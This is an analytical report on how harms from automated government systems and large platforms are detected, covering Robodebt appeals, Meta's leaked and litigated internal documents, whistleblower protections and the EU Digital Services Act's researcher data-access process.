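Australian tribunal members rejected debts calculated by averaging in 431 cases going back to 2016 and accepted averaging in 114, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department therefore lost on this point in 79% of those 545 cases. There was only about one ruling for every 700 people who later received refunds.

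The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so claimants couldn't cite each other's victories, although the department could see every decision. The department could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, which might have settled the question, but it corrected each successful claimant's debt and otherwise ignored the rulings. An agency that settles cases one at a time in this way can keep its rule even if it loses most of them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews told the Royal Commission she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme.

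Most people never appeal. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, or about 7%, while another 62,784 went unappealed. The few appeals were revealing, because judges upheld the fraud finding in just 8% of appeals, according to a February 2016 state auditor's review described in Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The auditor also found that the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, so some could not appeal in time.

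Robodebt made appeals harder by shifting the burden of proof to recipients. Under the old procedure, an official who suspected an overpayment had to check the file and, if necessary, ask the employer. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department also left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters to push people to respond online. Only about 40% of people made contact in its 2015 pilots, and the software could raise a debt against those who didn't. Someone who had moved house might first hear of the debt from a debt collector, without knowing there had been a decision they could contest.

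The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency track tribunal rulings of wider legal significance and bring them to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish such rulings. It also recommended that agencies open the rules of automated systems to independent experts. Publishing rulings looks cheaper than opening the rules, and it would let outsiders do the lawyer's calculation without a leak or a lawsuit. But it would miss people who never appeal. Finding them requires sampling uncontested decisions, as Michigan eventually did.

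### Who reports incidents

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024, drawn from a public incident database called the AIAAIC repository, and recorded who first disclosed each one. Some incidents had more than one source.

| Who disclosed the incident | Incidents | Share of 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and the general public | 76 | 38% |
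| News media | 49 | 24% |
| Police, courts, regulators and other authorities | 46 | 23% |
| Researchers and fact-checkers | 22 | 11% |
| Companies that developed the AI | 6 | 3% |
| Organisations that used the AI | 4 | 2% |
| Owners of large databases | 3 | 1% |
| Whistleblowers | 3 | 1% |
| Independent hackers | 2 | 1% |
| Not recorded | 14 | 7% |

Developers disclosed 3% of the incidents, and the organisations using their systems disclosed another 2%. Their combined share is close to the 5% that Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz attributed to internal monitoring in a different database. Both figures leave out problems fixed without disclosure.

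The 38% for victims and the public may overstate how effective complaints are for systems like Robodebt. The largest category in the study, with 78 incidents, was fake or non-consensual content such as deepfakes, and a person who finds a fake nude picture of herself online can recognize the harm without statistics. When government authorities used unlawful or otherwise problematic AI tools, journalists, researchers and official investigators made most of the disclosures.

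## Whistleblowers and internal documents

Whistleblowers account for very few recorded incidents, but a company's own documents can contain evidence that outsiders have almost no other way of getting, because the company can measure what happens to its real users and test software changes on some of them.

Meta compared what Instagram showed to teenagers with different views of themselves. Content that Meta classed as mature, risky or harmful made up 27% of what teenagers with a negative self-perception saw and 13.6% of what other teenagers saw, according to PhoneArena's *Particular Instagram users might be at risk because of personalized experiences*. Outsiders would find it hard to make this comparison, because test accounts have no self-perception and a data-donation project would have to find teenagers willing to share their feeds and answer questions about their bodies. Meta pointed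 out that teenagers who feel bad about themselves may seek out such content, so the study can't establish whether the content or the negative self-perception came first.

Internal documents also have dates, so the time from the earliest known document to publication is the minimum time the company knew about the harm before the public did.

### From employee to regulator and press

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager on a team that dealt with election misinformation. Facebook broke up the team in December 2020. Over the next few months she copied tens of thousands of pages of research, presentations and staff discussions from the company's internal network, where many of her colleagues could read the same material. By then she was in touch with Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal.

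Haugen left Facebook in May 2021. Lawyers from Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit, filed at least eight complaints for her with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, arguing that Facebook had misled its investors. The Wall Street Journal began publishing its series, the Facebook Files, on 13 September 2021. Haugen identified herself on television on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. Congress received redacted copies of the documents, and a group of other news organisations obtained these copies and began publishing their own articles in late October.

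Unlike the Journal, the SEC can demand further documents and impose penalties, but it investigates in private. The Journal published the evidence four months after Haugen left.

### What Instagram's surveys could prove

On 14 September the Journal reported that Facebook's researchers had repeatedly found Instagram harmful to a sizeable share of teenage girls. It quoted a slide from 2019: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

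Facebook's head of research replied in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021) that the Journal had misread the slides. The "one in three" referred only to girls who had said they were struggling with body image. Of those girls, 22% said Instagram made them feel better about it and 45.5% said it made no difference. For each of the other 11 problems on the slide, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

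Three days later Facebook released two slide decks with its own notes on each slide. Staff had shared one in October 2019 and the other in November 2019. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, the November deck, explains that fewer than 150 teenage girls, spread across six countries, had answered the questions about body image. With so few answers, it isn't even clear that more girls felt worse than felt better. Taking 32.5% as the share who felt worse and 150 as the number of girls:

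- gap = 32.5% − 22% = 10.5 points
- standard error = √[(0.325 + 0.22 − 0.105²) ÷ 150] = 6.0 points

The gap is at most 1.8 standard errors, a little below the usual threshold of about 2, even assuming the girls were a random sample, which they were not.

The survey in the October deck covered 1,296 teenagers in the United States and 1,309 in Britain. The Journal had reported from the deck that 13% of British and 6% of American teenage users with suicidal thoughts traced those thoughts to Instagram. Facebook replied that these percentages came from just 16 respondents, which it described as about 1% of everyone surveyed, though the exact figure is 0.6%. Because the survey went only to accounts with a current email address, it can't support an estimate for all teenage users.

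These surveys can't show whether Instagram caused the feelings. A girl who says the app made her feel worse has to guess how she would have felt without it. Facebook was right about this, and in its notes it calls the causal wording of its own slides "myopic". But the same objection applies to its reassuring numbers, which rely on teenagers to judge whether Instagram helped them.

Michigan Public (2021) contrasts the slides with decades of peer-reviewed research on young people and media. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who has reviewed that research, described its findings as "mostly null". The slides are much better evidence of what Facebook's staff believed than of harm to young people. Staff thought the problem was real enough to put in a headline for their colleagues, and the public didn't learn of it for almost two years.

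### The 2018 ranking change

The Journal's article of 15 September was about Facebook's main feed. In January 2018 Facebook had announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mostly between friends and family. To do this, it gave posts 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment, with adjustments for how close the people were. Before those adjustments, a post that provoked ten substantial comments would outscore one that received only 200 likes.

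In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that European political parties were complaining about the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change, but politicians have an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for their tone.

Facebook's changes to the weights provided stronger evidence. It had originally counted an angry-face reaction as five likes. According to documents that the Washington Post described in October 2021, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence after Facebook cut that weight to zero in September 2020, and they used Facebook as much as before. Test accounts could have recorded an increase in angry posts after 2018, but only Facebook could change the weight of one reaction and measure the effect on its users.

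Facebook had therefore corrected this part of the problem 13 months before the public heard of it, which makes the correction lag negative. An outsider who tested the feed in 2021 would have found that the angry-face reaction carried no weight. Facebook said, correctly, that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed, but this doesn't address the narrower finding about which posts the formula spread.

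### Scam adverts

Horwitz later moved to Reuters, where he also obtained Meta's internal guidelines for its chatbots. His Reuters article *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, published on 6 November 2025, was based on a cache of Meta documents from 2021 to 2025. In late 2024 Meta had projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. In a December 2024 document, Meta estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, or four or five for each of the roughly 3.4 billion people who used its apps daily.

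Meta was already known to carry scam adverts, and a British regulator had linked its products to 54% of payment-scam losses in 2023. Reuters then reported how Meta decided which adverts to keep. Meta's software estimated how likely each advertiser was to be committing fraud, and Meta banned only those rated at least 95% certain to be doing so. It charged likely fraudsters below that threshold more for their adverts. If the ratings were accurate, nine in ten advertisers rated 90% likely to be committing fraud were doing so, and Meta would keep doing business with all of them.

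Meta had also compared the cost of acting against scam adverts with the fines it might face. It expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the scam adverts with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted advertisers was not allowed to cost the company more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $135 million. If scams and banned goods still made up 10% of revenue, that limit equalled 1.5% of what Meta earned from them in those six months.

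Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but he gave no corrected figure. He said the 0.15% was a projection, not a hard limit, and that charging suspected scam advertisers more had reduced scam reports and, slightly, revenue. He said users' reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The fall may reflect real progress, or users may have stopped reporting scams because nobody responded. According to a 2023 document, Meta was ignoring or wrongly rejecting 96% of valid reports about scammers who messaged users.

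A second investigation, published on 15 December 2025 and reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, covered adverts bought from China. Meta calculated that 19% of its Chinese advertising revenue came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure. The figures suggest that Meta could halve the share when it tried, which nobody could have worked out from the adverts alone.

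Horwitz also ran his own test, using agencies that Meta listed as partners to buy adverts promising a return of 10% a week. More than 20,000 people saw them. The test confirmed that such adverts could still run in November 2025, after the documents were written.

### Documents disclosed in lawsuits

Lawsuits can make internal documents public without a whistleblower. In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Courts usually keep the documents confidential at first. The public sees them when lawyers quote them in a filing that the court releases unredacted.

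In November 2025, a court filing by school districts suing Meta and other platforms revealed a 2020 study called Project Mercury, in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen measured what happened when people stopped using Facebook. After a week, these people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta ended the project without publishing the results. Firstpost reports that one employee objected that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison".

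According to Fast Company, Stone's explanation was that the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects". People who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and so report that they do. The criticism is fair, because people know when they have given up Facebook. Mozilla could avoid this problem in its YouTube study by giving volunteers a button that secretly did nothing.

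Larger experiments before the 2020 US election found small effects. People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for only the first week. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041. An improvement of 0.06 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025) notes that fewer than 1% of those invited completed the study, and that the weeks before an election are an unusual time. A small average could also hide a large effect on a few vulnerable teenagers. Project Mercury is better evidence about cause than the Instagram surveys, but it tested the effect of leaving Facebook, and for only a week.

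Internal documents matter most when a case turns on whether a company misled people, because that depends partly on what it knew. Juries could find against Meta without settling the science. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, and on 6 August a judge added $567 million and required safety measures for young users. Also in March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for one young woman's depression and anxiety and awarded her $6 million. *Meta reaches $21.2b settlement over social media harms to children* (The Straits Times, 2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars) reports that the companies said they would appeal against the verdicts. In May Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first school-district case chosen for federal trial. Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group,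 expected the next such case to go to trial in January 2027.

Most US states had been investigating Meta since 2021, and many of them sued it together in October 2023. Their trial began on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later in a settlement. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement the same day for the 29 states in the federal case, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports. Other states need their own court orders before Meta pays them.

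News reports give different totals for the settlement. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) adds up the sums in the agreement to a maximum of $17.2 billion. Meta must pay about $12.2 billion of that, most of it over ten years. It owes the other $5 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube also come under similar limits and some of them take on comparable payments. The often-quoted $16.7 billion leaves out legal costs and a separate privacy settlement, and Meta's own figure of about $18 billion doesn't match the agreement.

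Under the settlement, Meta must limit under-18s to two hours a day across its platforms and lock them out between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent agrees otherwise. Messaging and videos of 22 minutes or more don't count towards the two hours. Meta must also ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. An independent auditor will check compliance and can take concerns to the states' attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It has until late February 2027 to make the main changes, almost five and a half years after the Journal's article on Instagram. It had already introduced stricter default settings for teenagers in 2024.

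Meta must also hide the number of likes from teenagers by default, an idea it had tested years earlier. According to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper based on internal documents, the company introduced hidden like counts in November 2019 to reduce teenagers' stress and improve its own reputation. The Journal reported in 2021 that Facebook's tests had found no change in users' overall well-being. The remedy the states won may therefore do little, although a test on some users can't show what would happen if their friends couldn't see likes either.

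### How long the public waited

| Subject | Internal evidence | Publication | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram surveys of teenagers | October 2019 | 14 September 2021 | 23 months |
| Parties' complaints about the 2018 ranking change | April 2019 | 15 September 2021 | 29 months |
| Estimate of 15 billion scam adverts a day | December 2024 | 6 November 2025 | 10–11 months |
| Rejected reports of scammers | 2023 | 6 November 2025 | 22–34 months |
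| Warning about Chinese adverts | April 2024 | 15 December 2025 | 20 months |
| Project Mercury | 2020 | November 2025 | 5–6 years |

Project Mercury has by far the longest interval, and it is the only one that ended through a lawsuit. In a lawsuit, someone has to be harmed, find a lawyer and sue, and the case has to survive attempts to dismiss it before the company hands over anything. The federal court began combining the youth-harm cases in 2022, three years before the filing about Project Mercury. An employee, by contrast, can copy a document the week it is written. The table includes only one lawsuit, though, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

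These intervals can't simply replace detection lags. Researchers were already arguing about Instagram and mental health in 2019, and victims of scam adverts had been complaining for years. In both cases the new information was mostly about the company's own estimates and decisions.

### What leaks leave out

Many of Facebook's roughly 60,000 employees at the time could open the documents that Haugen copied, but the public learned of the research largely because she was willing to risk her career and a lawsuit. She later told the New York Times that she was financially secure because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook dismissed in 2020, turned down about $64,000 in severance because accepting it would have required her not to criticise the company. Employees with a mortgage or a work visa may see the same evidence and not disclose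 it.

Several people shape the internal evidence before outsiders see it. Facebook's researchers highlighted the worst results in their slides, as Raychoudhury acknowledged, because they wanted colleagues to fix them. Haugen chose what to copy, and the Journal chose what to quote. In lawsuits, the plaintiffs quote the most damaging sentences, while the defendant can withhold communications with its lawyers. At the hearing where she approved the settlement, Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege. Publishing whole documents helps a great deal. For example, outsiders could check the "one in three" claim only once the full decks were public.

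A company can also protect itself by not studying the harm its products may cause. After the Facebook Files, Facebook restricted which employees could see discussions of some sensitive research. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on harm to children in its virtual-reality products. Meta denied this and said it had approved almost 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in that part of the business since 2022. If the researchers are right, the 2021 leak made the next one less likely to contain useful evidence. Legal requirements to measure certain risks would reduce the incentive to avoid such research, because failing to do a required study would itself be a violation.

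### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Before legislators wrote rules for employees of AI companies, whistleblowers had to rely on general laws, which protect people who report illegal conduct much better than people who report harmful but legal conduct.

The EU adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019 and gave member states until December 2021 to put it into national law. It covers breaches of EU law in listed areas such as consumer protection, product safety and data privacy. An employee who reasonably believes the information is true can report it inside the company or go straight to a public authority. If her employer then punishes her, it must prove that it had another reason. She can go to the press if the authority fails to take appropriate action, normally within three months. She can also go straight to the press if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger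 or that the authority would not deal with the matter. Many countries missed the deadline, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay.

The United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector whistleblowers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud, and some other frauds, to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects if their information leads to penalties above $1 million. The SEC also forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency. Because of these laws, Haugen's lawyers presented harm to teenagers as a matter of misleading investors.

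Neither act clearly protects someone who goes to a newspaper. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two auditors Boeing had fired for talking to the press. A 2016 law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or the government to report a suspected violation of law, but it does not cover disclosures to journalists.

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 generally lets federal civil servants tell anyone, including a reporter, about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, unless the information is classified or another statute forbids its release. They could therefore go to the press about such a danger in a government algorithm, whereas an engineer who did the same about her company's product could lose her job.

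## Legal access to platform data under DSA Article 40

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted on 19 October 2022, now lets researchers in the EU apply for the kind of internal evidence that Haugen had to copy in secret. It covers platforms and search engines that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". About 25 services have this status, including social networks, shopping sites and now ChatGPT, which has until the end of December 2026 to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

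Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms. Under Article 40(12), they ask a platform for data that is publicly accessible on it, and the platform decides whether they qualify. Under Article 40(4), they ask a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, to make the platform hand over data that the public can't see. Both routes are only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, the DSA's term for society-wide risks such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, minors or fundamental rights.

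### Requests for public data

Researchers want platforms to supply public data because copying it page by page is slow and several platforms have closed the interfaces that used to provide it. The conditions for access are fairly light. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explains that applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and take only what their research needs. They don't have to work at a university, so campaign groups and other non-profits can apply. The platform must give access "without undue delay", and in real time if technically possible, but no rule sets a deadline in days.

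Each platform writes its own application form and judges the answers, even though the research may embarrass it. Some platforms also demand information that Article 40 doesn't require. X rejects about three-quarters of applications and TikTok approves about three-quarters, according to snurb.info, the blog of the media researcher Axel Bruns. The same law binds both companies, so much of the gap probably comes from how each applies it, though they may also attract different applicants.

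Approval doesn't guarantee usable data either. Goanta and Iamnitchi, who tried to get data from TikTok, describe the company's research interface as "mysteriously incomplete and buggy" in *If at first you don't succeed*.

If a platform refuses a researcher access to data, the researcher can complain to a Digital Services Coordinator or the Commission. The Commission doesn't rule on individual refusals, but it can open proceedings if it suspects a platform is systematically breaking the rule.

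The Commission has taken one such case as far as a fine. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023. Its preliminary findings, announced in July 2024, included that X failed to give researchers access to public data and that X's terms forbade them to scrape it. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, a sum that also covered misleading "verified" badges and a deficient archive of adverts. The case took two years, so the fine came too late to help any researcher who had wanted X's data to study the European elections of June 2024.

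In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. Companies can reply to preliminary findings before any decision. The fine against X was the only one on the Commission's May 2026 list of enforcement steps on researcher access. The shopping site AliExpress had settled similar concerns in June 2025 by making commitments, which the Commission made binding.

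### What researchers can request under Article 40(4)

Public data mostly shows what people posted. Researchers need internal data to find out who saw those posts or what happened when the company changed its software. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets the detailed rules for access to this internal data.

Researchers may request data such as individual users' histories of what they saw and how they reacted, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the prices and targeting of adverts. They may also request records of changes to moderation systems and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform tries a change on some users and compares them with the rest.

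Some of the strongest evidence in Meta's internal documents was of these types, including the experiment with the angry-face reaction and the comparison of what different groups of teenagers saw on Instagram. A researcher studying risks in the EU can now request such data without waiting for a leak.

### From application to access

A researcher applies through an online portal, either to the coordinator in her own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. The coordinator in the platform's country decides in both cases. For Meta, X, TikTok and Google, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (Tech Policy Press, *Time to deliver*). The regulator's guide, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, encourages EU researchers to apply at home first because the regulator expects so many applications. The home coordinator then forwards the application with an initial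 assessment, which doesn't bind the Irish regulator.

The applicant must meet all the conditions for public data and several more. She must belong to a research organisation, such as a university, and promise to make her results publicly available free of charge. She must explain why the project needs each type of data and time period, and how she will protect the data. If she wants personal data, she also needs a legal basis for using it. Approval makes her a "vetted researcher" for that project only, and she must apply separately for each platform she wants to study.

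The coordinator has 80 working days to decide and must give reasons if it refuses. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", a formal demand that states when access must begin and end and how the platform must provide it. The platform may have to send the data to the researchers. For sensitive data, the coordinator can instead require a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system in which researchers analyse the data without taking a copy.

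The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it doesn't have access to the data, or that sharing the data would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. The coordinator has another 15 days to decide.

A platform that disagrees with the coordinator's decision can request mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline, and its decision stands if mediation fails. The table shows the time limits, with dates for a hypothetical application filed on Monday 1 March 2027. The dates do not account for public holidays.

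| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days | 21 June 2027 |
| Platform asks for changes | 15 days | 6 July 2027 |
| Coordinator decides on the changes | 15 days | 21 July 2027 |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days | 28 July 2027 |
| The two sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days | 25 August 2027 |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days | 20 October 2027 |

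The working days add up to 145, or 29 weeks. With the two periods of 15 calendar days, the total is

- 145 working days = 203 calendar days
- 203 + 30 = 233 days, or nearly eight months

If the platform accepts the request at once, the deadlines add up to 112 days. The procedure can take longer than either figure. The coordinator can extend the first step if it gives reasons and a new date, and the delegated act doesn't limit the extension or the time the coordinator may give the platform to deliver the data. The platform can also go to court despite mediation. Once she has the data, the researcher still has to analyse it and write up her results before anything counts as detection.

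### The first applications

The portal opened on 28 October 2025, three years after the EU adopted the law. Goanta and Iamnitchi's team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, applied the same day. They wanted to study the Romanian presidential election of 2024, in which hidden payments to influencers and political live streams on TikTok seemed to have given some candidates an unfair advantage. They asked for public posts that TikTok's interface did not reliably supply. They also asked for internal data, including content that users had reported and TikTok's guidelines for enforcing its rules.

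The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, 114 days later. The team had failed on five of seven conditions:

- They had not proved that they qualified as vetted researchers.
- They had said too little about their independence from commercial interests.
- They had not shown that they could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
- They had not sufficiently justified the data and the periods they asked for.
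- They had not explained well enough what they would publish, given the need to protect personal data.

The first failure was partly due to language. Goanta and Iamnitchi both work full time at universities, but they had sent the Irish regulator documents that were not in English or Irish, the only languages it reads. The other failures were substantive, and the two researchers mostly blame themselves for those. They had written something like a grant application, when the regulator needed a legal file that could survive a challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

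But two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot, hosted by the European Research Council, on how the procedure should operate. The team applied before the Irish regulator issued its guidance, which the law firm Matheson dates to February 2026. Later applicants could therefore do better, though a small group without legal support may still find the burden too heavy.

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access but that regulators were getting closer to granting it (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). On 16 September, the social scientist Katrin Weller told a conference in Hamburg that coordinators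 had still not approved any applications (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

The 80-day limit can't have worked as a simple deadline. Eighty working days from 19 May end at about 10 September, even allowing for Irish public holidays. By the time Weller spoke, all 49 applications should have had an answer, but none had been approved. Coordinators must have rejected them, extended the deadline or sent them back for more work. Weller's description suggests that coordinators often send applications back, since they go through several rounds with researchers before considering approval.

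One article reported that AlgorithmWatch already had access to internal data, but AlgorithmWatch's own pages mention only a request. The article was almost certainly wrong, because the statements from May and September rule out any access under Article 40(4) up to that point. No approval seems to have been made public between then and early December 2026. An approval would be hard to miss, because the coordinator must publish a summary of every reasoned request on the portal.

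### Harms found so far

Researchers have therefore detected no harm through Article 40(4), more than four years after the EU adopted it. There is also no well-documented case in which data supplied under Article 40(12) gave the first evidence of a harm. That provision's contribution is harder to trace, because researchers often combine supplied data with data they have scraped. But the recent findings about TikTok's commercial videos came from test accounts, and those about its feeds before the German election came from donated data.

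If coordinators start approving requests, the route will probably be more useful for measuring harms than for discovering them. An applicant has to say in advance which data she needs and why, so she must already suspect a harm. She also has to guess what data the platform holds. Platforms must publish data catalogues to help her, but Weller called the existing ones underdeveloped and highly superficial. Most journalists can't apply, although they often notice a harm first.

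With internal data, outsiders could measure harms far better than they can now. A harm that reaches 1 user in 10,000 would probably escape a panel of 1,900 volunteers. In exposure records for a random sample of a million users, researchers should find about 100 cases, usually between 80 and 120. Random sampling would also avoid the bias that arises when volunteers differ from other users. Researchers could count the real 13-year-olds who linger on every sad video, which they cannot do with test accounts. If the platform has kept old records, they might also establish when the harm began.

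A researcher who requests data under Article 40 loses the advantage of surprise. The platform learns from the reasoned request what she is studying, and it may then have weeks or months in which it could change its software before it must hand over the data. Users would benefit if the change removed the harm, and old records might still show what had happened. But a researcher who also wants to run test accounts would be wise to do so before applying.

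### Privacy, security and trade secrets

While the Commission was drafting the rules, platforms argued that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers would handle it negligently. They wanted researchers to be accountable for any misuse. The Cambridge Analytica case gives this concern a basis. In 2014 a Cambridge University academic used a personality quiz to collect data on Facebook users and their friends, and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

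Researchers reply that the same platforms regularly sell data. This is a good answer for public posts, which X sells in bulk, but a weaker one for the internal records covered by Article 40(4). A person's full viewing history can reveal an illness or a sexual orientation, and platforms don't normally sell such histories.

The delegated act includes safeguards to protect privacy when researchers use platform data. In a secure processing environment, each researcher has an individual login and sees only the approved data, and the environment records every visit. The act also states that Article 40(4) creates a legal obligation under the GDPR for the processing needed to provide the data. A platform must still follow the GDPR when it hands over data, but it can't cite that law as a general reason to refuse.

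Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that the contracts used to safeguard data may prevent a team from sharing it with anyone else, which would make it hard for other researchers to check the results. Outsiders caught ProPublica's error in the COMPAS analysis because the data was public. A similar error in an analysis done in a secure environment could go unnoticed unless a second team got permission to examine the data.

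Under the delegated act, commercial considerations such as trade secrets don't automatically justify refusing access, but they can justify tighter conditions, such as secure access instead of a copy. When a platform says that disclosure would endanger its service, the coordinator has to consider how likely and how serious the damage would be, and how far the conditions of access already reduce that risk. For example, someone who knew exactly how a platform detects spam could evade detection, so a coordinator might reasonably let researchers study a spam filter's results without letting them keep a copy of its settings.

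A platform can also resist data requests by reading "data" narrowly, since neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines it. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) found that platforms tend to take "data" to mean aggregated, anonymised datasets that they have defined in advance. That reading would exclude much of what makes internal data useful, and it fits badly with the delegated act's own examples, which include individual-level histories of what people saw.

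The hardest objection to overcome may be that the data doesn't exist. Under the delegated act, this is a valid reason to amend a request. A company that has never tested whether a feature harms teenagers has no test results to supply, so Article 40(4) doesn't remove the incentive to avoid such research.

### Why supplied data needs checking

Even a platform that cooperates can supply the wrong data. In 2018 Facebook agreed to share data with academics through Social Science One, a project to study the company's effect on elections and democracy. The main dataset, which Facebook released in February 2020, covered tens of millions of web links shared on Facebook, with figures on how many users had seen and clicked each one. Facebook added random noise to these figures so that nobody could work out what a particular person had done.

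In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a professor at the University of Urbino in Italy, compared the dataset with a report Facebook had just published on its most widely viewed content and found that the numbers didn't match. Facebook then admitted that the dataset left out about half of its US users, those whose activity gave no clear sign of their political leanings. It blamed a technical error and apologised. Researchers had been working with the faulty data for about a year and a half.

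The missing users did much more damage than the noise. Suppose that politically engaged people make up half of all users and that 30 in every 1,000 of them see a certain false story, compared with 10 in every 1,000 of the rest. These numbers are invented. The true rate is then

(30 + 10) ÷ 2 = 20 in 1,000

but the dataset gives 30, which is 50% too high. Random noise shrinks when researchers average over many links, because errors in one direction cancel errors in the other. Averaging 10,000 links reduces it by a factor of √10,000, or 100. It does nothing about the missing users, so a bigger study would only have made researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

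Outsiders can catch this kind of error if they have some of the same facts from another source. For example, they could collect records from data donors and check whether each one also appears in the platform's files. If the files omit a fraction m of all records at random, the chance that n known records are all present is

P = (1 − m)ⁿ

When half the records are missing, five known records are enough for a 97% chance of noticing the gap. When 5% are missing, it takes 59 known records for a 95% chance. These figures assume that records are missing at random, but Facebook's were not. If all the donors had been keen followers of politics, all their records would have been present and the check would have found nothing. The check therefore needs varied donors and files that contain individual records. Facebook's dataset contained only totals, so Giglietto could check it only against other totals.

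The delegated act makes such checks easier. Platforms must supply documentation with the data, such as codebooks and logs of changes, and must not restrict the analytical tools that researchers use. The act is also meant to let researchers combine the data with data from elsewhere. Giglietto found the error only because Facebook had happened to publish a second set of numbers, which is a good reason to keep test accounts, scraping and data donation going as other sources of data even if Article 40(4) eventually works well.

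### Regulators' own demands for data

A regulator that wants data for its own use doesn't have to be vetted. On 30 October 2026 the High Court in London rejected a challenge by Meta, TikTok and X to data demands from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. This was the first legal test of Ofcom's power to request data under the Online Safety Act 2023, according to *Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom* (Hudson, 2026).

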